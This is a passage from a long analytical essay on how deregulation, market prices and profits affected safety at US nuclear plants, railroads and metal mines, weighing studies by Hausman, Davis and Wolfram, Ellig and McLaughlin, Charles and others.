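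### From regulated prices to market prices

Under the old system, state commissions set each utility's prices high enough to cover its operating expenses and a return on its investment in power plants. A utility lost little when a reactor broke down, because it ran its coal or gas plants harder and the commission let it charge customers for the extra fuel. A commission could refuse to let a utility pass on the cost of bad management to customers, but rarely did. Commissioners had trouble telling mismanagement from bad luck, and they did not want to appear to put safety at risk.

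Some states tried to give utilities a stronger incentive. From 1988, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for every kilowatt-hour, and the plant's output rose. By the end of 1990, sixty reactors in sixteen states operated under some kind of incentive scheme, and the results were mixed. So some utilities that kept their reactors may also have had a financial reason to avoid breakdowns, which would make the effect of selling a reactor look smaller than it was.

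In the late 1990s, several states separated power generation from the business of delivering electricity to homes. They set up wholesale markets and strongly encouraged utilities to sell their power plants. The buyers, known as merchant generators, sold their electricity at market prices.

Critics of the sales feared that merchant generators would cut safety spending, because they keep whatever they don't spend and, unlike utilities, can't automatically charge customers for safety upgrades. Supporters expected the new owners to manage reactors better, which would also improve safety. Catherine Hausman tested both predictions against the reactors' records in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

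### Safety at the reactors that changed hands

Hausman, an economist at the University of Michigan, used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that utilities kept. She needed this comparison because American reactors in general had been breaking down less often since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. She also controlled for plant technology and size.

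Hausman used four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction), fires, escalated enforcement actions by the NRC, and employees' exposure to radiation. In her summary of the research, she reports that all four fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. She calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but the results held when she varied the statistical model.

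Some of the four measures are better evidence of care than others. Workers receive most of their radiation dose when a reactor is open for refuelling and repair, so an owner who shortens those periods will reduce exposure even if nobody is more careful. Enforcement actions are useful for detecting neglect because they cover violations that never interrupt production, but they also depend on how strict the inspectors are.

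*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the initiating events. After Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, the effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. *Comment* (Hausman, 2019) responded to the issues they raised.

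Dropping years of data makes estimates less precise, so the loss of significance does not show that the sales had no effect. But most of the sales took place by 2002, so if better ownership had clearly reduced malfunctions, the improvement should have been visible before 2008.

Davis and Wolfram looked at a similar measure, scrams, in a draft of their paper. A scram is an automatic emergency shutdown in which control rods drop quickly into the reactor core. They had daily records of 831 scrams from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Scrams fell by about 30 percent after a sale, but the p-value was 0.09, so the drop was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Those figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 65 percent fewer scrams to 5 percent more. In a simple plot of scrams per hour of operation, the rate fell across the whole industry, and the two groups of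 reactors hardly diverged.

The evidence is therefore fairly strong against the prediction that common malfunctions would become much more frequent. It gives weaker support to Hausman's conclusion that safety improved. Even an unchanged number of malfunctions, however, would mean fewer per hour of operation, because the sold reactors ran for more hours each year.

### Why the new owners wanted fewer faults

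Both results make sense given how a nuclear plant earns money. Nearly all its costs are fixed, including staff, whom the owner has to pay whether or not the plant is running. Davis and Wolfram put the fuel cost at about $7 per megawatt-hour, compared with a typical market price of $60. A typical plant with two reactors and 2,000 megawatts of capacity sells $120,000 worth of electricity every hour at full power. Once the plant is built and staffed, almost all of that is profit, so the owner wants to run it as much as possible.

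Suppose better pump maintenance would cost such a plant $1 million and reduce the chance of a five-day shutdown by ten percentage points. A five-day shutdown would lose $14.4 million in sales, so the maintenance saves $1.44 million on average, or about $1.27 million after subtracting the fuel an idle plant doesn't use. A merchant generator should pay for it, but a utility that can charge its customers for replacement power has much less reason to, because most of the saving would go to those customers.

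A serious fault can cost far more if the NRC keeps the plant closed while the owner corrects it. Closing the same plant for a year would cost the owner more than $1 billion in sales, assuming it would otherwise have run at full output. Owners therefore have a financial reason both to prevent breakdowns and to avoid worrying the regulator. In the earlier model, the sale increases L, the firm's own loss.

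But a higher market price also makes some safety work more expensive. An inspection that keeps the plant shut for an extra day costs the owner $2.9 million, so it pays for itself only if it prevents more than a day of unplanned shutdown on average. Doubling the price of electricity doubles both the cost and the benefit, so it does not make the inspection more worthwhile. The market most clearly rewards work that costs money but does not require stopping the reactor, such as better training or maintenance done while the reactor runs.

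The output data are consistent with this account. Davis and Wolfram found that operating efficiency rose by 10 percent after the sales, which was worth about $2.5 billion a year. They measured efficiency as a reactor's electricity output as a percentage of what it would produce running continuously at its original design capacity. The gain was 6.5 percentage points when they controlled only for changes over time, and 10.4 points when they compared each reactor with its own past. The sold reactors had lagged behind the others in the 1980s and 1990s but overtook them in the 2000s.

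Most of the gain came from less time out of service. The sale of a reactor added 13 or 14 operating days a year, which cut its outage time by about a third. While running, sold reactors did not use a higher percentage of their capacity than the others. Outages appear to have become shorter rather than much less frequent, although most estimates of frequency and length are too imprecise to be sure. A shorter outage may reflect better planning or a less thorough inspection, and Hausman's separate measures of safety matter because output figures are consistent with either.

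The new owners did cut staff. Average employment fell by 18 percent at the six sold plants for which Davis and Wolfram found data, and by about 6.5 percent at 24 plants that utilities kept. They estimate that extra job cuts on this scale would save less than $300 million a year across all the sold reactors, compared with $2.5 billion in extra electricity. Running the plants reliably was far more profitable than cutting the payroll, so the owners had reason to stop well before the cuts led to shutdowns.

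Ownership also became more concentrated, which could have raised efficiency without any change in incentives. A company with one reactor might hire contractors for each refuelling, roughly every eighteen months, whereas a company with ten can employ a permanent team and move it from plant to plant. In the draft, each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with an efficiency gain of 0.48 percentage points. On average, the number of other reactors run by a reactor's operator rose from under three to over six, which would account for about two of the ten points. The authors conclude that consolidation explains very little of the overall increase.

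The reactors faced unusually weak competition. They are so cheap to run that the market almost always buys everything they produce, whereas a coal plant may stand idle when a rival offers cheaper power. A reactor owner that spends an extra week on a repair loses that week's electricity sales but keeps its place in the market. One owner could hardly beat another by cutting corners first, so there was little competitive pressure in Dafoe's sense. The reactor sales therefore provide evidence about what happens when hazardous firms are paid for each unit they produce and earn large margins on it, but not about what happens when rivals race to launch a product or undercut each other until the margin disappears.

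### Accidents that outage costs do not prevent

The desire to avoid shutdowns protects the public only from hazards that are likely to cause shutdowns. An emergency diesel generator, for example, powers a reactor's cooling pumps if the grid fails, but a reactor could run profitably for years with a faulty one. An owner who thinks only about lost output will maintain the main turbine first.

The owner of a faulty generator still faces the risk that an accident could destroy the reactor, or that an inspector could discover the fault and order the plant to stop. An accident is unlikely in any given year, and the owner's loss from it leaves out the harm to people nearby. A shutdown order may be much more likely, but that depends entirely on the regulator. Hausman says her explanation relies heavily on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that her results might not hold if safety rules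 became less strict.

Because no one can measure the risk of a catastrophic release directly, Hausman presumes that reactors with fewer fires, malfunctions and violations are also less likely to have a disaster. That seems reasonable if good managers prevent all kinds of trouble. It would be wrong if owners improved the equipment that earns money and neglected the backups, since malfunctions would fall while the risk of disaster rose. Carroll's distinction between reliability and safety, mentioned earlier, matters here because the market pays for reliability.

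High electricity prices sometimes reward an owner for running a reactor that ought to be shut down. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, note that wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 2,000-megawatt plant earns $6 million an hour, fifty times the usual amount. An operator who hears an odd vibration during a price spike has a strong reason to delay investigating until prices fall in the evening. A utility with regulated prices earns nothing extra during the spike, so it doesn't have this incentive to delay.

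Davis and Wolfram checked whether merchant reactors were more likely than others to be running when prices were high, and found almost no difference. This is limited reassurance, because they used daily average prices from 2001 to 2009, which would smooth out a spike lasting a few hours.

Hausman is also concerned about plants close to retirement, whose owners have the short horizons that Panzar and Savage described and may skip repairs that would have paid for themselves over another twenty years. None of the 103 reactors in the efficiency study had closed by 2011, so the sales provide little evidence of how owners behave when a plant is about to close permanently.

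### Cost-cutting at Northeast Utilities

A company can also neglect a reactor without facing market prices. Northeast Utilities was a regulated utility in New England whose nuclear plants included Millstone in Connecticut. In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal describe how the company set out in the mid-1980s to become a low-cost producer, a strategy then fashionable among management consultants. Its managers kept to the strategy for about a decade, despite strong resistance from employees, regulators and the public, and achieved much of the planned cost-cutting. The board did not restrain them as the risk grew that the NRC would declare the company's three large nuclear plants unsafe.

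For years the strategy seemed to work. According to the publisher's description of *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal's book on the case, earnings, share prices and executive pay improved overall while operational failures became more severe and regulators stepped up their actions. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that after the shutdown, a new chief executive of the nuclear business found low standards, equipment in poor condition and badly deteriorated relations between staff and managers at Millstone. He had begun his civilian nuclear career there when it was one of the industry's leading operators.

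Northeast Utilities shareholders sued, claiming that trustees and officers had mismanaged the company's nuclear plants. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997) describes a settlement in which the officials' insurers agreed to pay the company $25 million, less lawyers' fees. In a federal criminal case, the company also admitted 25 offences, including faking the qualifications of control-room operators. AP's *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* calls the penalty it agreed to the largest in the history of commercial nuclear power.

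The case undermines the idea that regulated prices keep nuclear owners careful. A regulated utility can usually keep what it saves until the state commission next resets its prices, so it too has some reason to cut costs. It would also lose less than a merchant generator if the cuts eventually stopped a reactor.

The Millstone case also shows a weakness in the argument from lost output. Cutting maintenance improves profits immediately, but at Northeast Utilities the shutdown came about ten years later. A long closure is extremely expensive for shareholders, but a manager whose pay depends on this year's earnings may have left before it happens. Market prices would have made Millstone's closure more expensive, but not sooner. Most reactor sales took place between 1999 and 2002, so data that end around 2009 may not show a decline this slow.

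Millstone also complicates the comparison between the two groups of reactors, because Connecticut opened its electricity market and the plant's reactors were among those sold. Davis and Wolfram found that ten reactors had outages of a year or more between 1996 and 1998, and utilities later sold seven of them. Some of the later improvement could therefore be a recovery that would have happened under any owner. When Davis and Wolfram excluded these outages, the efficiency gain was smaller but still large.

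The effect of long outages on the safety measures is harder to predict. A closed reactor cannot scram, so long outages would make the years before the sale look artificially safe in scram counts, but enforcement actions would make the same years look unusually dangerous. Using only one of these measures could therefore give a misleading answer.

### The danger of rapid change

While the sales were still under way, the NRC commissioned researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and two consulting firms to study industries that had deregulated earlier. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, published in 2001, covers American airlines, American railroads and British nuclear power. The researchers reviewed published studies and interviewed managers, union representatives and regulators. They did no statistical analysis of their own, and the NRC had asked them to concentrate on possible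 harm. Their findings are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

Safety records generally improved in both transport industries after deregulation. In Britain, competition led nuclear plant managers to focus more on reliable equipment and compliance with the rules. The researchers concluded that deregulation was compatible with safety, especially where safe equipment also earned revenue. Hausman later gave the same explanation for her results in the United States.

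Problems arose in areas that contributed less directly to revenue. British nuclear companies cut their workforces sharply and hired more contractors. Safety regulators worried that the companies were losing employees who knew their plants' history and that the remaining staff were working too much overtime. The regulators added a new condition to reactor licences and began requiring companies to show in advance that major reorganisations would be safe.

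The researchers warned mainly about the size and speed of the changes. When a new owner takes over a plant, responsibilities move between people and experienced staff may leave. Any harm might last only until the new organisation settles down, but even a temporary lapse could be serious in a nuclear plant. Adjustment can also take a long time, as airlines and railroads were still changing more than twenty years after deregulation.

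Hausman's results suggest that the sales did not cause a lasting decline in safety, but they cannot rule out a brief one. At 0.73 scrams per reactor per year, the 48 sold reactors would have about 35 scrams a year. If the disruption of a sale raised each reactor's rate by a quarter for one year, there would be about nine extra scrams in total, which chance alone could produce.

In the earlier industries, the link between financial trouble and safety problems was clearest at small, unprofitable companies, much as Rose found for airlines. British nuclear companies received extensive subsidies in the years just after privatisation, and the NRC study suggests that job cuts and other threats to safety might have been worse without them. American merchant reactors had large operating profits during the period that Hausman studied. Neither country's experience shows what happens when a private reactor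 owner goes through a long period of low prices without help.

Regulators also differed in how well they prepared. The Federal Aviation Administration lost staff and money around the time airlines were deregulated, and later found it had too few people for the extra work. Britain's nuclear inspectorate expected privatisation to increase its workload and hired a modest number of staff in advance. The researchers think this planning may have prevented some problems.

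### Inspectors, insurance and rival operators

The new American owners entered a market with strong controls. In 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 employees and an annual budget of $1 billion, according to Taylor and Wolak. It stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can watch daily work and check equipment without waiting for the company to report a problem. In the mid-1990s NRC inspectors identified dozens of problems at several reactors, which led to the long outages of that period. Inspectors can therefore make a hidden fault expensive for the owner before it hurts anyone.

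*Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, proposes removing the NRC from civilian nuclear policy. Hausman's findings on the reactor sales do not support this proposal, because the NRC supervised every reactor she studied. She also thinks strict safety regulation is always necessary.

Liability law works in the opposite direction. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies must pay for an accident. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined the Act's effect on safety incentives. At the time, the Act required plants to maintain cover of about $660 million. The figure is far higher today, but the cover still has two layers. Each plant buys ordinary insurance, and if the damage exceeds that policy, all reactor owners contribute to a shared second layer.

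With a hundred reactors in the scheme, an owner whose reactor causes a disaster therefore pays about as much into the second layer as the owner of any other reactor, roughly 1 percent of the layer for each reactor. Anthony Heyes, an economist who examined the Act for the Cato Institute, another free-market organisation, writes that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. Shavell's judgment-proof utility escapes the full cost because it runs out of assets, but under Price-Anderson even a rich company escapes most of it. The owner still loses its reactor and years of profit from it, but Hausman considers the remaining incentive inadequate.

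Sharing the bill gives reactor owners a reason to care about each other's safety, but public opinion gives them a stronger one. Electricity can come from many other sources, so voters and governments can abandon nuclear power after one bad accident, as several European countries decided to do after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

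The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams visit plants and assess their equipment, staff, procedures and management. By 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 reviews. Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major part in improving American reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own supervision over the same period, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

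INPO has no legal power to close a plant and relies heavily on embarrassment. Once a year it gathers the chief executives in one room and shows them how every company scored, from best to worst. One executive said that nobody there wanted his peers to see him as a poor performer. At first INPO sent its detailed reports to the whole industry, but it softened its criticism because the executives feared bad publicity. Later it sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive says that this made discussions franker. The public has little way to check the quality of these private reports.

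The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO can do when a company resists. INPO's reviewers found that the plant's managers were not enforcing standards and had too little support from the parent company, Philadelphia Electric. A second review a year later again found serious problems, which a stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive did not solve. INPO then convened a panel from other nuclear companies, which harshly criticised Philadelphia Electric's senior managers. The board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors carried out the reforms.

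Owners can cooperate like this partly because they don't lose customers by sharing a safer method. If one reactor runs better, the others still sell all their power. Peer pressure can still fail, however. INPO had been reviewing plants for about five years when Northeast Utilities began cutting costs, and it did not prevent the decline at Millstone.

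## Railroads after partial deregulation

US railroads were in far worse shape than the airlines or nuclear plants when they gained the freedom to set prices. Since 1887, federal law had required each railroad to publish its prices and carry freight for anyone who paid them. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) explains that railroads could not offer individual customers discounts to win freight back from trucks, pipelines and barges. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which controlled prices, also made them keep many rural branch lines open after most of the traffic had gone.

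### Price control and neglected track

*Railroad Safety Findings*, part of a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the railroad industry's annual after-tax return on investment had fallen from 5.3 percent in 1929 to 1.2 percent by 1975. With returns that low, railroads struggled to raise capital and could not pay for enough maintenance out of earnings, and by 1975 they had put off about $6.6 billion of it. Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, had gone bankrupt in 1970.

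The neglect showed in the causes of accidents. Between 1966 and 1974, accidents due to track defects rose by 106 percent, allowing for inflation and changes in traffic, while those due to equipment or human error fell by about 15 percent. Heavier freight cars, which wear out track faster, probably contributed. Accidents also harmed people outside the industry. From 1969 to 1975, accidents involving one type of tank car killed 20 people and forced about 40,000 to evacuate.

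Lack of money may not have been the only obstacle to repairs. A railroad that had to keep a loss-making line open had little reason to fix it, even with outside funding. In 1976 Congress authorised $1.6 billion to help railroads catch up on maintenance. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in *Federal Assistance To Rehabilitate Railroads Should Be Reassessed* (1980) that much of the money was unused and few railroads still seemed to want aid solely for overdue maintenance.

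### The Staggers Act

The Staggers Rail Act of October 1980 ended most price control, allowed private contracts between railroads and their customers, and made it easier for railroads to abandon unprofitable lines. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) could still review prices where customers depended on a single railroad. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) continued to regulate safety, including the condition of track. Congress was trying to rescue the industry. *Study Background, Charge, and Approach*, from the National Academies, notes that the Act's stated purposes included restoring the railroads' facilities and finances, whereas airlines and trucking were not in financial distress when Congress deregulated them.

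Investment in track rose considerably from 1982. On the largest freight railroads, annual accidents fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, although freight traffic doubled.

But the accident rate peaked in 1978, so it was already falling two years before the Act and about four years before the surge in track investment. Federal track inspections also increased sharply after 1978. Safety regulators told Congress in 1995 that deregulation had simply given railroads the money to respond to the FRA's demands. Savage notes that track spending and inspections rose together until the mid-1990s, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement in safety.

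Congress deregulated trucking and airlines at about the same time as it partially deregulated railroads, so worker injuries can be compared across the three industries. Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, compared each with similar occupations in manufacturing. Railroad work had been getting more dangerous before deregulation and became much safer as the industry's finances recovered. Injury rates in trucking and aviation stayed about the same, which suggests that freedom to compete is not enough to make work safer.

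Railroad accident rates also leave out harm outside the railroads. Savage's 2003 paper cites Kenneth Boyer's estimate that deregulating rail and trucking moved some freight onto the roads, causing at least 30 and perhaps 230 extra deaths there a year.

### Ellig and McLaughlin's estimate

Ellig and McLaughlin make the strongest claim for deregulation in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, a 2016 study of eight large freight railroads. They measured regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and weighting each part of the rulebook by the probability that it applied to railroads. This produced one index for safety rules and another for economic rules.

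The regression relates accidents per hundred million train-miles to both indexes two years earlier, whether the Staggers Act was in force, and a steady time trend. It also allows the effect of the rules to change once the Act was in force. Before the Act, accident rates tended to be lower when there were more safety rules and higher when there were more economic rules. Afterwards, additional safety rules made no detectable difference. In the most detailed version, the Act accounts for about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate, from 2,292 in 1978 to 358 in 2013.

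Ellig and McLaughlin both worked at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which generally favours deregulation, and the railroads' trade association supplied some of their data. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and an academic journal published them. Mercatus's summary of the study calls it "clear" that economic deregulation improved safety more effectively than safety regulation did. Ellig and McLaughlin are more cautious in the paper's conclusion, where they write that the Act "may be responsible" for most of the improvement, but in the introduction they state without qualification that removing economic regulation made railroads substantially safer.

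There is very little data from before the Act. Only about 24 of the 274 yearly observations come from before 1981, and they begin in 1978, the worst year for accidents. Ellig and McLaughlin say they get similar results using just the three years before and after the Act, but the equation they print for those years does not match. Its coefficient for the Act is positive and statistically insignificant, and only a term that fades with time indicates fewer accidents.

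A more serious problem is that the 89 percent figure seems to come from a calculation that leaves out part of the Act's effect. In the simplest version of the regression, the authors estimate that the Act led to 1,839 fewer accidents per hundred million train-miles in 2013. They count only the terms for the Act alone and omit the terms for how the Act changed the effect of the rules, so the estimate applies to an industry with no federal rules. With both indexes at their average values, the omitted terms add back about 2,900 accidents, and the Act appears to have made railroads more dangerous. That isn't believable either, because it assumes that a pattern from a few years around 1980 would have continued for decades. A result that changes sign so easily can't support a share as precise as 89 percent.

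Counting words like "must" in the rulebook is also a poor measure of enforcement, because the FRA could double its inspectors without changing the rules. Ellig and McLaughlin cite a 2002 study by Scott Dennis, which found that track accidents varied with investment but not with federal inspections. They acknowledge that safety rules may have prompted some of that investment.

### Freer, richer and fewer

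The Staggers Act increased some kinds of competition and reduced others. Railroads could now cut prices to compete with trucks. But the Act ended open routing, which had let a customer make one railroad hand a shipment to another even if the first could carry it the whole way. Mergers then left fewer competitors. There were 41 railroads in the largest size class in 1980 and eight in 2015.

Profits recovered over the same period. GAO's *Railroad Regulation* (1990) found that the Act had improved the large railroads' finances and helped them repair their facilities. Savage reports that prices fell, and Ellig and McLaughlin attribute the recovery largely to lower costs and higher productivity.

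Railroads also became safer without spending on safety, because they did less switching, the work of sorting cars and moving them between trains. McLaughlin (2022) calculates in *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties* that an hour of switching in 2019 was 2.7 times as likely to kill or injure a worker as an hour of ordinary train operation. He was objecting to a proposal that would have made railroads hand more cars to their rivals. Switching had fallen from 30 percent of train-miles in the mid-1970s to about 11 percent, partly because railroads ran more trains that carried a single cargo from origin to destination. Savage thinks the decline in switching explains some, but not all, of the fall in accidents.

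Ellig and McLaughlin have stronger evidence for switching than for investment. Switching fell at every railroad after the Act. Capital spending was clearly linked to the Act only when they left the regulation indexes out of the analysis. Even then, the time it took for spending to rise varied from within a year at three railroads to nearly seven years at Conrail, the successor to Penn Central.

### Market concentration and accidents

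In *Safety in Numbers?*, Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal examined the number of competitors more directly, using nearly 200,000 accident reports from 1975 to 2016 and treating each state as a separate market. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the railroads' market shares, on a scale where four equal railroads score 25 and a monopoly scores 100.

A 20-point rise in the concentration index was associated with about one fewer accident per state every three months. At 2016 levels, that is about 0.4 percent fewer accidents for each 1 percent rise in concentration. At the averages for the whole period, the same estimate is only about 0.14 percent, because accidents used to be much more common.

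States with concentrated markets might have fewer accidents for other reasons, such as flat terrain or little traffic. The researchers therefore controlled for each state's permanent characteristics, the season, railroad mileage and the local economy. They also controlled for anything that affected a whole region in a given year, such as a new technology or a hurricane. With these controls, the estimated effect shrank by about four-fifths but remained statistically significant.

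This still does not isolate the effect of mergers, because concentration also changes when a small railroad opens or one company gains traffic from another. The index is also rather crude. The researchers had no figures for each railroad's mileage by state, so they divided its national mileage equally among the states where it ran. Ellig and McLaughlin examined individual mergers and found no consistent effect on accidents.

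The result also reverses when Shashoua and colleagues include only the largest railroads, which had about 80 percent of the accidents in 2015: more concentration is then associated with more accidents. The researchers think this reversal is misleading because the analysis leaves out much of the market, but it is still a strong reason for caution. They found no effect on fatal accidents, which are too rare to tell much from this test.

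The study tested three explanations for why concentration might improve safety, one at a time. Capital spending accounted for 67 percent of the effect, fewer employee hours for 78 percent and less switching for 68 percent. These shares total more than 200 percent, so the explanations must overlap heavily. The tests also left out the controls for each year. Railroads merged, cut staff, switched fewer cars and had fewer accidents over the same four decades, and such shared trends can be mistaken for cause and effect.

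If the main result is right, it supports the view that profit margins pay for safety. A railroad with fewer rivals can earn more from each shipment and spend some of the extra money on track. Shashoua and colleagues also cite a 1983 study by Devra Golbe, which found that profitable railroads had fewer accidents than unprofitable ones even before deregulation. The main result counts against the view that competition improves safety, because states with more evenly matched railroads should then have had fewer accidents.

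However, some of the benefit of mergers may not come from changes in margins or competition. Suppose one railroad carries grain from a farm town to Chicago and another takes it on to New York. If they merge, the cars no longer have to be transferred between railroads in Chicago, which removes some dangerous work. Customers in the farm town had only one railroad before the merger and still have one, so competition there doesn't change. Accidents would fall even if the merged company earned no more and spent nothing extra on safety.

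### East Palestine and the dispute over cost-cutting

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. About 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. Three days later, crews released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2024 that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed. Heat detectors beside the track had not warned the crew in time to stop the train safely. The board also found that the continued use of an older type of tank car had made the chemical release worse, and that burning the vinyl chloride had been unnecessary. It did not mention staff cuts in its statement of probable cause.

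Critics of the industry object more broadly to precision scheduled railroading, a way of running railroads with fewer staff and less spare equipment. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, calls it a scheme to "cut staff and backup resources" and pass the savings to shareholders. Similar worries arose long before the derailment. GAO reported in 1997 that members of Congress and railroad workers feared that smaller workforces and track networks could compromise safety.

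Neither statistical study can settle this dispute, because their data end in 2013 and 2016, before most large US railroads adopted precision scheduled railroading. Shashoua and colleagues found that fewer employee hours were associated with fewer accidents, but they counted hours for every kind of job, so the finding provides little evidence about cuts to inspection crews.

Before 1980, railroads often could not afford to repair their track. Norfolk Southern earned more than $3 billion in 2022, so it could have afforded more heat detectors or more inspectors. If its critics are right, it had too little reason to spend the money on preventing a derailment. It later agreed to pay $600 million to settle claims by residents and businesses, on top of the cost of the cleanup.

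## Coal mines and oil companies when prices are high

Mining and oil provide a more direct test of whether valuable industries are safer, because world prices can change a company's income even when its operations stay the same. When Russia exported large amounts of aluminium after the Soviet Union dissolved, the price fell and American producers earned less for the same work. Gold prices also depend heavily on interest rates and exchange rates. If higher income makes firms more careful, injuries should fall when prices rise.

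Competition barely changes in these booms. A gold mine can sell everything it digs at the world price, so it doesn't compete with other mines for customers. Railroad deregulation changed prices, profits and competition together, whereas a rise in the gold price mainly raises the value of each ton of ore.

### Why a high price can help or hurt

When metal prices rise, a mine can better afford to replace worn machinery, and lenders charge it less because it looks more likely to repay. But, as at a reactor, higher prices also make it more expensive to stop work to train miners or support an unstable roof.

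Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, put both effects into a model. A mine chooses its output q and its safety equipment E to maximise

p·q − κ·A(q, T(q), E) − R(p)·E

Here p is the price of the metal, A is the number of accidents and κ is the cost to the mine of each accident. T is safety training, which falls as output rises because training takes miners away from digging. R is the cost of financing a unit of equipment, which falls when the metal price rises.

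After a price rise, the mine produces more, often by moving into deeper or less stable ground that was not worth mining before. It also trains its workers less. Both changes cause more accidents. Cheaper financing, however, leads the mine to buy more equipment, which prevents some accidents. The model does not determine which effect is larger, but it predicts that money from any other source will reduce accidents, because the mine buys equipment without a reason to dig faster.

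The model holds κ constant when the price rises, so it omits the extra revenue that a mine loses if an accident closes it during a boom.

### Injuries at American metal mines

Charles and colleagues tested the model on US metal mines between 1983 and 2015, using prices for 16 types of ore. They did not include coal. For every metal except molybdenum, the United States produced less than a tenth of the world's supply, so no single American mine could affect the price. The researchers compared the change in price over a year with the change in a mine's injuries one quarter later.

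| Measure | Change after a 1 percent price rise |
|---|---|
| Mines in operation | +0.09% |
| Workers per mine | +0.23% |
| Hours worked per mine | +0.33% |
| Injuries and illnesses | +0.14% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Violations found at routine inspections | +0.13% |

Metal prices vary a lot, so these seemingly small effects can matter. If the same relationship held for larger price changes, a doubling of the price would mean about 11 percent more injuries per worker.

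The rise in violations suggests that managers were partly responsible. Charles and colleagues counted only violations from routine inspections, which happen whether or not a mine has had an accident. The paper's introduction reports that violations inspectors blamed on high negligence also rose, by 0.05 percent for each 1 percent increase in the price. A later passage gives the figure as 6 percent, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

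Miners may report more injuries in good times, when they are less afraid of losing their jobs, but severe injuries, which are hard to hide, increased too. New workers explain part of the rise. Injuries among people with less than six months at the mine rose about three times as fast as among longer-serving workers, but both groups' injuries increased.

One weakness is that the paper reports a higher injury rate even though hours worked rose faster than the number of injuries, which would mean fewer injuries per hour. This may be due to how the paper handles quarters with no injuries, which are common at small mines. The regression uses the logarithm of each quarter's injury rate, with a small constant added because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On that scale, going from no injuries to one is a very large change, and it makes little difference whether that injury occurred over a thousand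 hours of work or two thousand. A small mine that doubles its hours will have injuries in more quarters, so its measured rate can rise even if each hour is as safe as before.

Charles and colleagues got nearly the same result with a method that needs no added constant, but they applied it to the number of injuries rather than the injury rate. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that more miners get hurt in a boom than that each hour of mining becomes more dangerous. Either way, the extra revenue did not reduce the number of injuries.

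### Money from a sister mine

To separate the effect of having more cash from the effect of higher prices, the researchers looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more cash that it can spend at the gold mine, where an hour of lost work costs no more than before.

A 1 percent rise in the average price of the metals produced by a mine's sister mines reduced the mine's own injury rate by 0.021 percent. The result was almost the same when the researchers counted only sister mines in other counties, which makes it less likely that companies were just moving workers between sites. Prices of metals that the company did not produce had no effect.

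In the same sample, a rise in a mine's own price increased its injury rate by 0.118 percent, more than five times as much. The comparison is imperfect because nobody observed how much cash the sister mines passed on. Still, it supports the view that extra money improves safety when it doesn't come with a reason to work faster.

Injury rates also rose more at mines that belonged to larger companies, by 0.164 percent for each 1 percent increase in the price of their own product, compared with 0.074 percent at mines that stood alone. Charles and colleagues suggest that a mine with a parent company could already afford equipment, so the extra revenue only made stopping work more expensive. The difference between the two groups narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 percent level.

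### Short booms and lasting wealth

A temporary price rise may be more dangerous than a permanent one because it adds less to what a mine's owner would lose in a disaster. A mine expected to make a profit of $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $200 million today at 5 percent interest. If the price of its metal rises enough to double that profit for three months, the mine is worth only $2.5 million more, so a disaster that closed it for good would cost the owner about 1 percent more than before. If the higher price is permanent, the possible loss doubles to $400 million.

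Stopping work for a day costs the same whether a price rise is short or permanent. In the model from the first section, both kinds of rise increase c, the full cost of safety work. A permanent rise also increases L, the loss from an accident, which a short boom leaves almost unchanged.

The owner can also put off some safety work until a boom ends. Ore left in the ground this month will still be there next year but may be worth less, so the owner has good reason to mine it now and postpone training. Some of that delay is sensible, and it does little harm if the training eventually happens. But the owner gains nothing by postponing training if the price will stay high.

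Charles and colleagues found that prices from more than a year earlier had no clear effect on current injuries. There was no sign that a boom left a mine safer afterward, even though equipment bought in good years keeps working after the price falls. The study compares changes over a single year, so it cannot show how decades of prosperity affect a mine's safety.

### Do profitable coal mines have fewer injuries?

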